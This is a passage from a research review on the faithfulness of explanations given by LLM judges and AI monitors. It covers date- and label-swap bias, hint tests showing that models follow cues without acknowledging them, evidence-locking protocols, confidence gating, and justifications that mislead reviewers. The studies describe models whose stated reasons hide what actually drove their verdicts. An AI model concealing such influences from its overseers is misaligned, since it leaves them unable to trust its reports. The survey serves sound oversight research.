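In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave two responses invented dates, one old (1950) and one new (2025), and then swapped the dates. The table shows how far the swap moved each judge's choices towards the "new" response, and how often the judge's reason mentioned the dates.

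| Judge | Factual answers: shift, in points | Dates mentioned | Creative writing: shift, in points | Dates mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points and never mentioned the dates. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned them on factual answers but shifted about as much as the judges that didn't, so mentioning the dates did not remove their influence. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found that justifications never mentioned the labels that had shifted the verdicts.

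The output format may partly explain what the judges' reasons leave out. Marioriyad and colleagues had each judge name its choice before writing a short reason. The judges are also fairly old models.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) suggests that the problem remains for judges that are themselves agents. A note asserting that a run contained a certain fault moved the verdict far more than a note asking the judge to check for that fault. Notes had the largest effect when attributed to a domain expert and the smallest, though still substantial, effect when attributed to an earlier LLM judge. On four of five datasets, notes asserting failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes asserting success. If one monitor passes its suspicions to a second, the second could therefore raise extra false alarms, each with a rationale that never mentions the first monitor.

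### Recording the evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues, whose label swaps were an early example of a faithfulness check above, ran five versions of each comparison in their May 2026 study while keeping the texts fixed:

| Condition | What the judge sees beside the summaries |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | The correct source labels |
| Flip | The source labels swapped |
| Placebo | A credible badge that carries no information |
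| Reveal-after | Swapped labels, then the correct ones after the verdict |

In most tests, the same LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was no good reason to prefer either one. Five open judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters still changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases when shown the correct labels.

The judges also rewrote their explanations when the verdict stayed the same. The reported change, 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, is hard to interpret. By the study's formula, it would mean that the numerical representations of the two explanations point about 120 to 128 degrees apart. Unrelated directions are 90 degrees apart, so a larger angle is implausible for two texts about the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

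The new wording leaned towards the label in about 43% of cases for Mistral and 25% to 35% for Llama, but in at most 10% for the other three judges. Much of the rewriting therefore changed the wording without leaning towards the label.

Tapwal and colleagues' remedy, *Proof-Before-Preference*, splits the judgment into separate turns:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary. Each note must quote the passage that supports it, and the judge may not state a preference.
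2. The software locks the notes. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. The scores determine the ranking, and the judge justifies it in one sentence that refers to the locked notes.

They compared this with a direct verdict and with a prompt that names the same four criteria but doesn't lock any evidence. In one test, they padded a summary with redundant text to see whether the judges would favour it.

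| Measure | Direct verdict | Criteria only | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts revised after the correct labels appeared | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Ties declared when no labels were visible | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Share of the shift in verdicts that favoured the padded summary | 35–70% | 90–97% | 0–18% |

When the prompt named the criteria but didn't lock the evidence, labels swayed the judges as much as before, and padding swayed them more. The criteria may have only given the judges better-sounding excuses, since a long summary offers more to praise under "completeness". Locking the notes made the judges harder to sway. More ties alone don't explain this improvement, because the criteria-only prompt produced nearly as many ties, and judges given that prompt still revised most of their verdicts.

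The evidence covers only small models and summaries, and the study gives no confidence intervals. The judges could still see the labels while writing their notes, so a label could have affected which passages they quoted. When a label is irrelevant, removing it from the prompt is simpler.

A monitor's operator can't remove every misleading cue, because some, such as the length of the log and the size of the refund, are part of the run. Recording evidence first could help with these. In the refund case, the monitor would list the six steps of the shop's procedure and quote the log line that fulfils each one. It would leave the entry for the eligibility check empty, which would document the missing action even though there is no line to quote. Locking the notes prevents later changes, but they could still be wrong when the monitor writes them.

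### Hint tests of written reasoning

Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before their answer. This text often doesn't reveal what drove the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted biasing features in prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, and found that models followed these cues without mentioning them. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

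*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. For each switch, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it relied on the hint. Models did so in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference.

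A second classifier, which looked for keywords and sent unclear cases to three LLMs, gave quite different rates:

| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
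| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion, probably because a model can mention a professor without admitting that it deferred to one. Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its earlier rate, but Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a looser definition of acknowledgment, so the models may well not have become more candid.

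The most useful result for monitoring is that models mentioned the hint far more often in their reasoning texts than in their final answers. By a rough keyword count, they mentioned it in about 87.5% of reasoning texts and 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. A reviewer usually reads the final answer, which contains the monitor's rationale. An operator with access to the reasoning text should keep it, because it may reveal an influence that the rationale leaves out.

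### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation involves many factors, and a short text has to leave some out. An explanation that omits the hint could still describe other steps that contributed to the answer.

They first repeated the usual test on three small models. The models left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. They then ran other tests on these cases, including one that replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. It changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, so the models had been using the reasoning in those cases.

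Another experiment measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, given question x and reasoning c. Let x_h be the question with the hint, and c_h the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = E\,[\,p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\,], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = E\,[\,p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\,].$$

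The indirect effect is measured by giving the model the original question together with the reasoning it wrote under the hint. With the professor's hint, this effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore carried part of the hint's influence and wasn't only a justification written after the fact.

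Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 samples. For two other kinds of hint, more samples barely raised it for the small models. Any model that occasionally mentions a hint will show such a rise, though Zaman and Srivastava take it as a sign that single explanations are incomplete. If a model mentions the hint in 10% of independent samples, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, but a reader who sees a single explanation still has only a 10% chance of learning about the hint.

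The LLM that decided whether an explanation mentioned the hint was also weak. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests that don't rely on sampling, this time using only explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

Their objection refutes the claim that an explanation is worthless whenever it omits a hint, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to decide whether to trust a verdict. If a professor's opinion leads a model to build a one-sided case for the wrong answer, that case does affect the answer, but it hides the opinion's influence, which is what the reader most needs to know about.

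The same applies to monitors. Suppose a note from an earlier reviewer prompts a monitor to look closely at the refund run, and the monitor finds the missing check. Its rationale can safely omit the note, because anyone can confirm the missing check in the log. But if a monitor flags any large refund and cites the missing check as its reason, its rationale misleads the reader about how it will treat the next large refund.

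### Reasons before or after the verdict

Results are mixed on whether writing the reasoning first improves the verdict, as it might if reasoning affects the answer. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two judges decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met specific criteria. The judges wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. The correct labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models.

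Giving the verdict before the critique produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. Models trained with verdict-first judges also had the best average result in 12 of 16 comparisons. The advantage was clearest for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes a bad critique first, the critique may distort its verdict, which can't happen if the verdict comes first. Verdict-first judges accepted more answers that met the criteria, but also more that didn't. For a monitor, a similar shift could mean fewer false alarms and more missed faults, or the reverse, depending on how the question is worded in the prompt.

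In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict also supported it more consistently. This isn't evidence that the critiques are faithful, since a judge that has already given its verdict only needs to write a critique that fits it.

Planning before the judgment seems to help more reliably than free commentary. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often judges contradict themselves when ranking six similar answers. One measure covers preferences that don't reverse when the two answers swap places, and another covers sets of preferences that can't form a ranking, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. When the judge wrote its own grading criteria once per question and applied them to every pair, the first measure fell by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%. More reasoning effort also helped one OpenAI model. Consistency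 doesn't guarantee accuracy, although judges that scored better on these measures also made fewer errors on labelled benchmarks.

The effect of putting the explanation before or after the verdict depends on what the judge writes and how capable it is. Quoted evidence and fixed criteria give the judge a basis for its verdict, while a weak judge's free-form critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. An operator can test both orders on the same labelled runs and compare the accuracy of the verdicts and explanations.

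### Asking whether the explanation would work

Checking explanations by hand is slow, so operators may want a second LLM to do it. The obvious approach is to ask it whether the reasons are correct. Arunkumar tested this in November 2026 on explanations of refused requests, such as the housing application that fails because of both the family's assets and its home. Three judges each gave 2,800 explanations two ratings from 1 to 5, one for whether the reasons were true and one for whether changing exactly the facts they named would get the request approved. The AUROC measures how well each rating separated explanations that could work from those that couldn't.

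| Judge | Reasons rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC, correctness rating | AUROC, "would it work" rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

When asked about correctness, the judges passed nearly every explanation. Part of the reason is that a single true ground for refusal is enough to make an explanation correct, whereas an explanation can work only if it names at least one changeable fact from every independent ground. But the judges' correctness ratings also barely distinguished explanations that cited a true ground from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56.

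The outcome question forces a judge to work through the consequences, and GPT-6 Luna did equally well when it was the only question in the prompt. But the AUROC of Luna's overall quality rating fell from 0.94 to 0.89 when Arunkumar asked for that rating separately. The rating had done better before partly because Luna had just answered the outcome question.

Changing the request for an explanation can also help. When Arunkumar told models to name every rule behind the refusal, the share of explanations that could work rose by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve. Asking models to tell the person what to change made almost no difference in the three models tested.

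A monitor's operator could ask a second judge the outcome question as "If the agent had done the eligibility check, would this run be clean?" To answer, the judge has to look for other faults, such as an invented promise that a courier will collect the item. In a simulated shop, the operator can find the true answer by repairing the step and replaying the run. Replays may not be possible for live runs, so the operator could first use the simulated ones to check whether the second judge is more like GPT-6 Luna or Qwen3.8.

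## Does low confidence predict a bad explanation?

Gating on verdict confidence is appealing largely because it needs no second judge and no replays. But it helps only if explanations tend to be bad when confidence is low, and nobody appears to have tested this directly on monitors. The closest evidence comes from language models that solve problems or label text, and from older classifiers that make predictions from tabular data.

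### Confidence in the explanation itself

Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) made one of the first attempts to measure how certain a model is of its explanation, in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*. They gave three OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, maths word problems and common-sense questions, and asked the models to rate their confidence in their own explanations. The ratings averaged 94% and most were close to 100%, so they were almost no help in telling explanations apart.

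A second measure was how well the chains of thought agreed when Tanneru and colleagues asked each question in ten paraphrases, or sampled five responses to the same wording. They counted two steps as matching if a separate language model classified one as following from the other. To measure faithfulness, they used Lanham and colleagues' test of cutting each chain short and checking whether the answer changed.

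Datasets with more consistent explanations generally had more faithful ones too. But cutting chains of thought short gives only one faithfulness figure per dataset, so the comparison for chains of thought rests on five data points. That comparison can't show whether the inconsistent explanations within a dataset are the unfaithful ones, and a gate has to pick out individual explanations.

Tanneru and colleagues also report that correct answers came with more consistent explanations than wrong ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only four of 20 comparisons. All four were for InstructGPT, the oldest of the three models, on maths problems.

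### Answer entropy and unfaithful answers

A study from November 2026 scores faithfulness one answer at a time. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested five open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems and on questions that combine facts from several articles. They calculated the score for an answer as follows:

1. The model writes a solution in numbered steps, followed by its answer.
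2. Another LLM reads the solution and lists the smallest set of earlier steps from which the answer follows. This set is the answer's *support*.
3. The researchers record the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the answer in three situations: with all the steps in view, with only the support in view, and with no steps in view.
4. They measure how far the probabilities move between these situations.

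The distance they use is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. With q for the question, a for all the steps, s for the support and y for the answer's tokens, the two distances are

$$D_1 = \sum_t \text{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid q, a, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, s, y_{<t})\bigr), \qquad D_2 = \sum_t \text{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid q, s, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\bigr).$$

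D₁ measures how much the answer depends on steps outside its support, and D₂ measures how much it depends on the support. The *answer-level unfaithfulness* is D₁/(D₁ + D₂), the share of the total dependence that the written argument doesn't account for.

In one example, a model finds the area of a circle from its equation by rearranging it, completing the square, finding a radius of 5 and calculating an area of 25π. The answer needs only the last step, and the solution's unfaithfulness score is practically zero. The researchers then added a private note saying that an expert had given the answer as 25π, and told the model not to mention the note. The written solution stayed valid and kept the same structure, but the score rose to 0.125. Such notes also raised the main model's average score on all three datasets, for example from 0.031 to 0.050 on one set of maths problems. The score therefore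 responds to an influence that a reader of the solution couldn't see.

Liu and colleagues compared this score with the entropy of the answer, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens. For a choice between "faulty" and "clean", entropy is highest when each has a probability of 0.5, so high entropy means low confidence. Across all models and datasets, more uncertain answers tended to be more unfaithful, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. This is the best evidence so far that low confidence can reveal a defect in an LLM's explanation.

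However, part of the correlation may be built into the measure. Many final answers copy the result of the last step. When they do, the model is almost certain of every token whether it sees the whole solution or only that step, so both the entropy and D₁ are close to zero. Anything that disturbs the copying raises both.

The results for earlier steps fit this suspicion. Each step has its own support, so Liu and colleagues could also calculate a score and an entropy for each one. In one analysis of the maths problems, the correlation between the two was 0.65 for the final answer, 0.23 for steps one link away from it, and slightly negative for steps further back. When the model could write its solution in any format, the correlation stayed positive, falling with distance from 0.48 to about 0.2. Unfaithfulness over the whole solution was not clearly linked to the answer's entropy, with correlations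 of 0.04 to 0.15 for the largest model. Low confidence in a verdict might therefore show that it fits badly with the rationale, but reveal little about how the monitor arrived at that rationale.

Unfaithfulness also had no consistent link to correctness. For the largest model, the AUROC of unfaithfulness for picking out wrong answers works out at 0.44 on both sets of maths problems and 0.63 on the questions about articles. An answer can follow faithfully from a false step. Wrong answers also depended more on their support than correct ones did, with an AUROC of 0.76 for D₂ on one set of maths problems. This is probably because a model can often guess the answer to an easy problem without reasoning, so its steps matter most on the hard problems that it gets wrong. Hiding a monitor's rationales for high-entropy verdicts could therefore leave a set that is more faithful but no more accurate.

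The hint experiment also suggests a case where the correlation could fail. An expert's endorsement would probably make a model more certain of its answer. A gate on confidence would then show the answer even though the endorsement had made it less faithful.

### Rationales that give away a wrong label

An operator can also do the reverse and use the explanation to predict whether the verdict is right. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, by Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, tests this on transcripts of maths lessons. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled teachers' remarks with one of six "talk moves", such as restating what a student said or pressing a student for reasons. The prompt asked for a short reason only when the LLM found a move. The task is close to a monitor's, because a monitor also reads someone else's words and explains only what it flags.

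Trained educators had already labelled the same remarks. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 30,300 LLM labels to predict whether each label was correct from the words in the LLM's reason for it. The classifier was given neither the lesson nor any confidence score. It was right 81.1% of the time on transcripts left out of its training.

The published precision and recall imply that about 540 of every 1,000 labels were correct. Keeping only the labels the classifier approved would retain about 461 of the 540 correct labels and 110 of the 460 wrong ones, raising the share of correct labels from 54% to 81%.

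The researchers attribute some of this success to hedging. Reasons for wrong labels were usually longer and used words such as "might" and "could" more often, while reasons for correct labels used slightly more words such as "because". One of their examples makes the hedging result look less clear. The LLM wrote that the teacher clarifies why a measurement "might not be the whole volume". The label was wrong, and the researchers took "might" as a sign of the LLM's uncertainty, but the word describes the content of the lesson, not any doubt about the label.

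Mismatches between the reason and the label seem to be the more useful clue. For the label "restating", which covers exact repetition, words such as "verbatim" and "repeats" in the reason indicated a correct label, while "clarify" and "rephrase" indicated a wrong one. A teacher who rephrases a remark isn't repeating it exactly, so the reason contradicts the label. Similarly, a monitor might flag a skipped eligibility check and then write that the agent "confirmed the order's status before paying".

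The method worked less well where the judgment needed more interpretation. On the move in which a teacher gets students to respond to each other's ideas, a general classifier scored an F1 of 0.15, while a classifier trained for that move alone reached 0.46. The method also worked less well for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with an F1 of 0.75, than for GPT-5 and o3, which both had F1 scores above 0.85. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that errors become harder to detect as models write more fluently. All four models are now old, so this kind of filter may be less effective today.

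These results only partly support the gate's assumption. They show that wrong verdicts tend to come with recognisably worse explanations, which agrees with the finding on reward models that wrong verdicts nearly always come with flawed critiques, but not that confidence separates good explanations of correct verdicts from bad ones. They also show that gating could hide useful evidence, because the rationale for an uncertain flag may contain the contradiction that would let a reviewer recognise a false alarm.

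### Learning to reject poor explanations

The strongest evidence against the assumption comes from classifiers for tabular data. The football test described at the start, in which confidence ranked explanations no better than chance, was part of a larger study by Stradiotti and colleagues. They propose REX, which trains a separate model to score explanations. REX applies selective prediction using this score instead of confidence. It outputs the prediction and its explanation when the score reaches a threshold, and withholds both otherwise. A monitor that followed this rule would suppress a correct alarm if its explanation scored too low, so an operator would probably want to use the score to withhold only the explanation.

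The explanations are lists of importance scores, one for each feature of the case. In the main experiments, an explanation counts as good only if it passes three tests:

- **Faithfulness.** Changing the features that the explanation marks as important should change the prediction, and changing the others should not. The least faithful 10% of explanations fail.
- **Stability.** Running the explanation method again should give similar scores. The least stable 10% fail.
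- **Plausibility.** The explanation should give weight to features that experts consider relevant and none to features that they consider irrelevant. It fails if it gets half or more of the listed features wrong.

REX learns from labelled examples, using the importance scores and the measured faithfulness and stability. The researchers compared it with the usual confidence measure for a two-way prediction, which is the gap between the two probabilities. The table shows the AUROC of each for ranking good explanations above poor ones on three of the five datasets.

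| Prediction | Confidence | REX |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a breast cancer patient will need surgery | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Whether a person is asleep, from brain waves | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Whether a person has a high income | 0.58 | 0.94 |

An AUROC of 0.24 is far below the 0.5 expected by chance. It means that if we pick one good and one poor explanation at random, the poor one belongs to the more confident prediction 76% of the time. A gate that shows the confident cases would select for poor explanations. On the sleep data, 40% of the explanations were good. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width for good and poor explanations, and the gate shows the more confident half, 22% of the shown explanations would be good, compared with 58% of the hidden ones.

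The reversal on the sleep data persisted when the researchers changed the set-up. The AUROC was 0.27 when an LLM judged plausibility, 0.37 with a different explanation method, and 0.22 to 0.28 with stricter and looser cut-offs for faithfulness and stability. These results show that the relationship between confidence and explanation quality can reverse, but not that it often does, because they all come from the same kind of classifier, trained on only 100 examples of sleep data.

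One possible cause is the plausibility test. An explanation of a sleep prediction passes only if it gives weight to at least three of four brain-wave band ratios that sleep researchers use. The classifier may be most confident when a few other features all support the same prediction. Even an accurate explanation of that prediction would then fail the test.

The simulated labels also inflate REX's scores. The faithfulness and stability labels come from applying cut-offs to measurements that REX receives as inputs, and the plausibility label follows from the importance scores, which it also receives. On the income data, an explanation is plausible if it gives no weight to at least two of sex, race and native country, so REX can learn to check those three scores. An AUROC of 0.94 therefore shows that REX can recover a known formula from examples. When people rated the football explanations,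 REX's AUROC was only 0.64, still better than the 0.46 for confidence.

When the least faithful and least stable 20% of explanations counted as failures, instead of 10%, confidence's AUROC rose to 0.68 on the cancer data and reached 0.76 on a fourth dataset, which describes portraits of people. On these two datasets, confidence seems better at detecting explanations that misdescribe the classifier or vary from run to run than explanations an expert would reject.

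### Unstable explanations of confident predictions

Many explanations of this kind come from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It replaces some of a case's features with values from other cases and records how the prediction changes. Trying every combination would take too long, so SHAP usually tries only a sample of them, and a different sample can give a different explanation.

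In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on each prediction, keeping the classifier and the case fixed. One classifier gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. In one run, the three most important features were the credit amount, existing credits and the loan's duration. In another, they were the applicant's savings, checking account and credit history. No feature appeared in the top three in more than three of the five runs. An applicant who wanted to improve the outcome would get different advice depending on the run.

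That applicant is an extreme case. In the same dataset, a typical prediction had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Instability was common in a larger dataset of 45,000 borrowers, where two runs of one type of neural network disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons.

Hwang and colleagues compared the stability of explanations for confident predictions (probability above 0.9 or below 0.1) and uncertain ones (0.4 to 0.6). The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, consistent with the gate's assumption. But explanations of confident predictions also differed at least as much as randomised rankings did. On the 45,000 borrowers, confident predictions had less stable explanations than uncertain ones for several types of classifier.

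The "randomised" comparison rankings are shuffled versions of one shared ranking, so they still resemble each other. On the smaller loan dataset, the threshold for the top three features is so low that replacing one of them exceeds it. The result therefore means that explanations of confident predictions often differ noticeably from run to run, not that they are pure noise.

The researchers suggest that small differences between features may explain the pattern. Only 6.7% of the 45,000 borrowers got into serious payment difficulties. For most of the others, a classifier can confidently predict no trouble without any one feature standing out, so a small sampling error can change the order of the features. A monitor explaining why a run is clean would have the same problem, since it could cite dozens of unremarkable facts. For a "faulty" verdict, it can usually cite something specific.

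Sampling more background cases makes the explanations more stable. On the borrower data, the top three features differed by more than the threshold in 49% of comparisons with 100 background cases per run, and in 19% with 1,600. Much of the instability therefore comes from the explanation method rather than the classifier, so there is no strong reason to expect the classifier's confidence to predict it.

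### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data but isn't a good reason for it. In the portrait dataset, the classifier predicts a person's gender from other attributes. The shortcuts there include smiling, glasses and blond hair, which Stradiotti and colleagues list as misleading clues.

Confidence can't reveal a shortcut, because it measures how often verdicts are right, not why. Suppose 95% of an agent's refunds above $500 are faulty. In half of the faulty ones the agent skipped the eligibility check, and in the other half it ignored a restocking fee. A monitor that uses only refund size flags all refunds above $500 with a confidence of 0.95 and always gives the skipped check as its reason. Of 1,000 flags, 950 are correct, so the monitor is perfectly calibrated, but the stated reason is right in only 475. None of the 1,000 explanations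 mentions the refund's size, which caused the verdict, and raising the confidence threshold to 0.94 would hide none of them.

The shortcut also persists after the pattern that created it disappears. If engineers repair the agent, large refunds are no longer usually faulty, but the monitor keeps flagging them at 0.95 confidence until someone compares its verdicts with new labels. Running the monitor again wouldn't expose the problem, because it would give the same verdict and reason. An operator would have to change the suspected cue, for instance by reducing the refund to $50 without adding the missing check, and see whether the verdict or its confidence changes.

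### How far the evidence carries over to monitors

The AUROC values for tabular classifiers don't transfer to LLM monitors. A tabular classifier's predictions are explained by a separate program, such as SHAP, that probes the classifier. An LLM monitor writes both its verdict and its explanation from the same reading of the run, so there is more reason to expect its confidence to predict explanation quality. But SHAP's scores always come from the classifier's actual outputs, even when they vary, while a monitor can invent a reason that has nothing to do with its verdict. The judges did this when a date swayed their choices and they never mentioned it.

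The argument about shortcuts does transfer, because it assumes only that a monitor's confidence reflects how often its verdicts are right. The lesson from the sleep data also transfers, so an operator has to check the direction of the relationship between confidence and explanation quality before relying on it.

The two LLM studies are closer to monitoring, but neither fully tests whether low confidence predicts a bad explanation. Liu and colleagues measured confidence and faithfulness together, but their models were solving problems rather than judging another system's work. Those problems also had many possible answers, while a monitor usually chooses between two. Ahtisham and colleagues studied something very similar to a monitor's flags but didn't measure confidence. Neither study checked whether an explanation of a correct verdict named the right fault.

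Taken together, the evidence suggests that confidence detects some kinds of bad explanation much better than others:

| What is wrong with the explanation | Does low verdict confidence reveal it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| It explains a false alarm | Yes, to the extent that confidence reveals wrong verdicts | LLM judges and labellers |
| The verdict depends on more than the reasons offered for it | Often, though part of the link may come from the measure | LLMs solving problems |
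| It changes from run to run | Partly, with many confident exceptions | Tabular classifiers |
| It cites the wrong step or fault type for a real fault | Unknown, and likely only if the verdict and the citation share evidence | Theoretical models, with no direct test on monitors |
| It hides a shortcut | No, if the shortcut usually gives the right verdict | Argument, with examples from tabular data |
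| People who know the subject disagree with it | No, in the one test with human ratings | A tabular classifier |

Operators can rely most safely on the first row, but it mostly reflects doubt about the flags themselves. The fourth row matters most to a reviewer with a real fault to find, and an operator has to compute the AUROC on correct flags to fill it in.

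## How explanations change what reviewers believe

Many wrong explanations accompany confident verdicts, so some will reach a reviewer whatever threshold the operator sets. The damage they do depends on whether the reviewer notices the errors. The reviewer may be a person, or a second model that confirms or dismisses the monitor's flags. In most of the research, readers judge whether an AI system's answers to questions are correct. A monitor's verdict corresponds to the answer, so accepting a wrong answer is like confirming a false alarm.

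### Error verifiability

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) use the term *error verifiability* for how well a written justification helps a reader tell correct answers from wrong ones. The reader's accuracy alone is a poor measure of this, because if a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time. Accuracy also includes answers that are easy to check without a justification.

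Zhu and colleagues therefore collect two judgements of each answer, one made from the answer alone and one made with the justification. They sort the answers into four cells:

| Cell | Answer | Judgement from the answer alone | What a good justification does |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Correct | Accepted | Keeps the reader's trust |
| FN | Correct | Rejected | Wins the reader over |
| TN | Wrong | Rejected | Leaves the error visible |
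| FP | Wrong | Accepted | Exposes the error |

The score for each cell is the share of judgements that are right once the reader has the justification. *Balanced verifiability* is the average of the four:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(v_{\text{TP}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FP}})$$

A reader who accepts everything scores 1 on both cells of correct answers and 0 on both cells of wrong ones, which averages to 0.5, the same as guessing.

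The study also tested 19 university students on 40 answers to competition-style maths problems. They judged 83.6% of the answers correctly when they saw the answer alone and 80.9% when it came with a justification. Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the gap is about four judgements out of 152 and could easily be chance. The results show no measurable harm from the justifications and no sign of a benefit.

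Three small commercial language models gained much more. When they had to reply at once, their accuracy rose from 55.0% with the answer alone to 84.8% with the justification. But they also reached 85.0% without the justification when they could first write out brief reasoning of their own. The students also had time to think, with a few minutes per problem. A justification therefore seems to help mainly readers who would not otherwise work through the problem, which may well include busy reviewers.

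### Accurate models with convincing mistakes

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five benchmarks and found that better models generally wrote justifications that made their remaining mistakes harder to spot. The table shows four of the models on grade-school maths, with the small language models as readers.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced verifiability | Errors recognised, if rejected before | Errors recognised, if accepted before |
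|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 0.80 | 76% | 60% |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88% | 0.79 | 77% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 0.57 | 26% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97% | 0.64 | 43% | 22% |

When the readers saw DeepSeek-V3's justifications, they accepted 74% of the wrong answers they had rejected from the answer alone. That figure probably overstates how persuasive the justifications were. The readers reasoned before judging a bare answer but replied at once when they had a justification, so some of the wrong acceptances may come from thinking less. DeepSeek-V3 also made few errors, probably on the hardest questions, and some of those could be mistakes in the answer key. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. On competition maths, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90% of the time and had the highest verifiability of all seven models, 0.83.

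Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better, may contribute to the problem. A round of this training raised Tulu's accuracy on grade-school maths from 66% to 82%, but the share of errors that readers recognised after first accepting them fell from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes every justification more fluent and so removes the clues that reveal a wrong one.

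A stronger model can still be the better choice. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 22% of the problems, and readers accepted between 24% and 40% of those errors, so accepted errors made up 5% to 9% of all its answers. For DeepSeek-V3, the figure was 3% to 4%. An operator who upgrades a monitor should therefore expect fewer mistakes to get past reviewers, but also that reviewers will catch a smaller share of the mistakes the new monitor makes.

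### A second model as the reviewer

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read images. Each model judged GPT-5.4 mini's answers to 180 questions about medical scans, charts and pictures. Of these answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were correct. Cai and colleagues kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation. The table gives averages over the 14 judges.

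| Text beside the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including threats, yet on average they did no more damage than a plain justification. A monitor's rationale can have this effect even if it isn't written to persuade.

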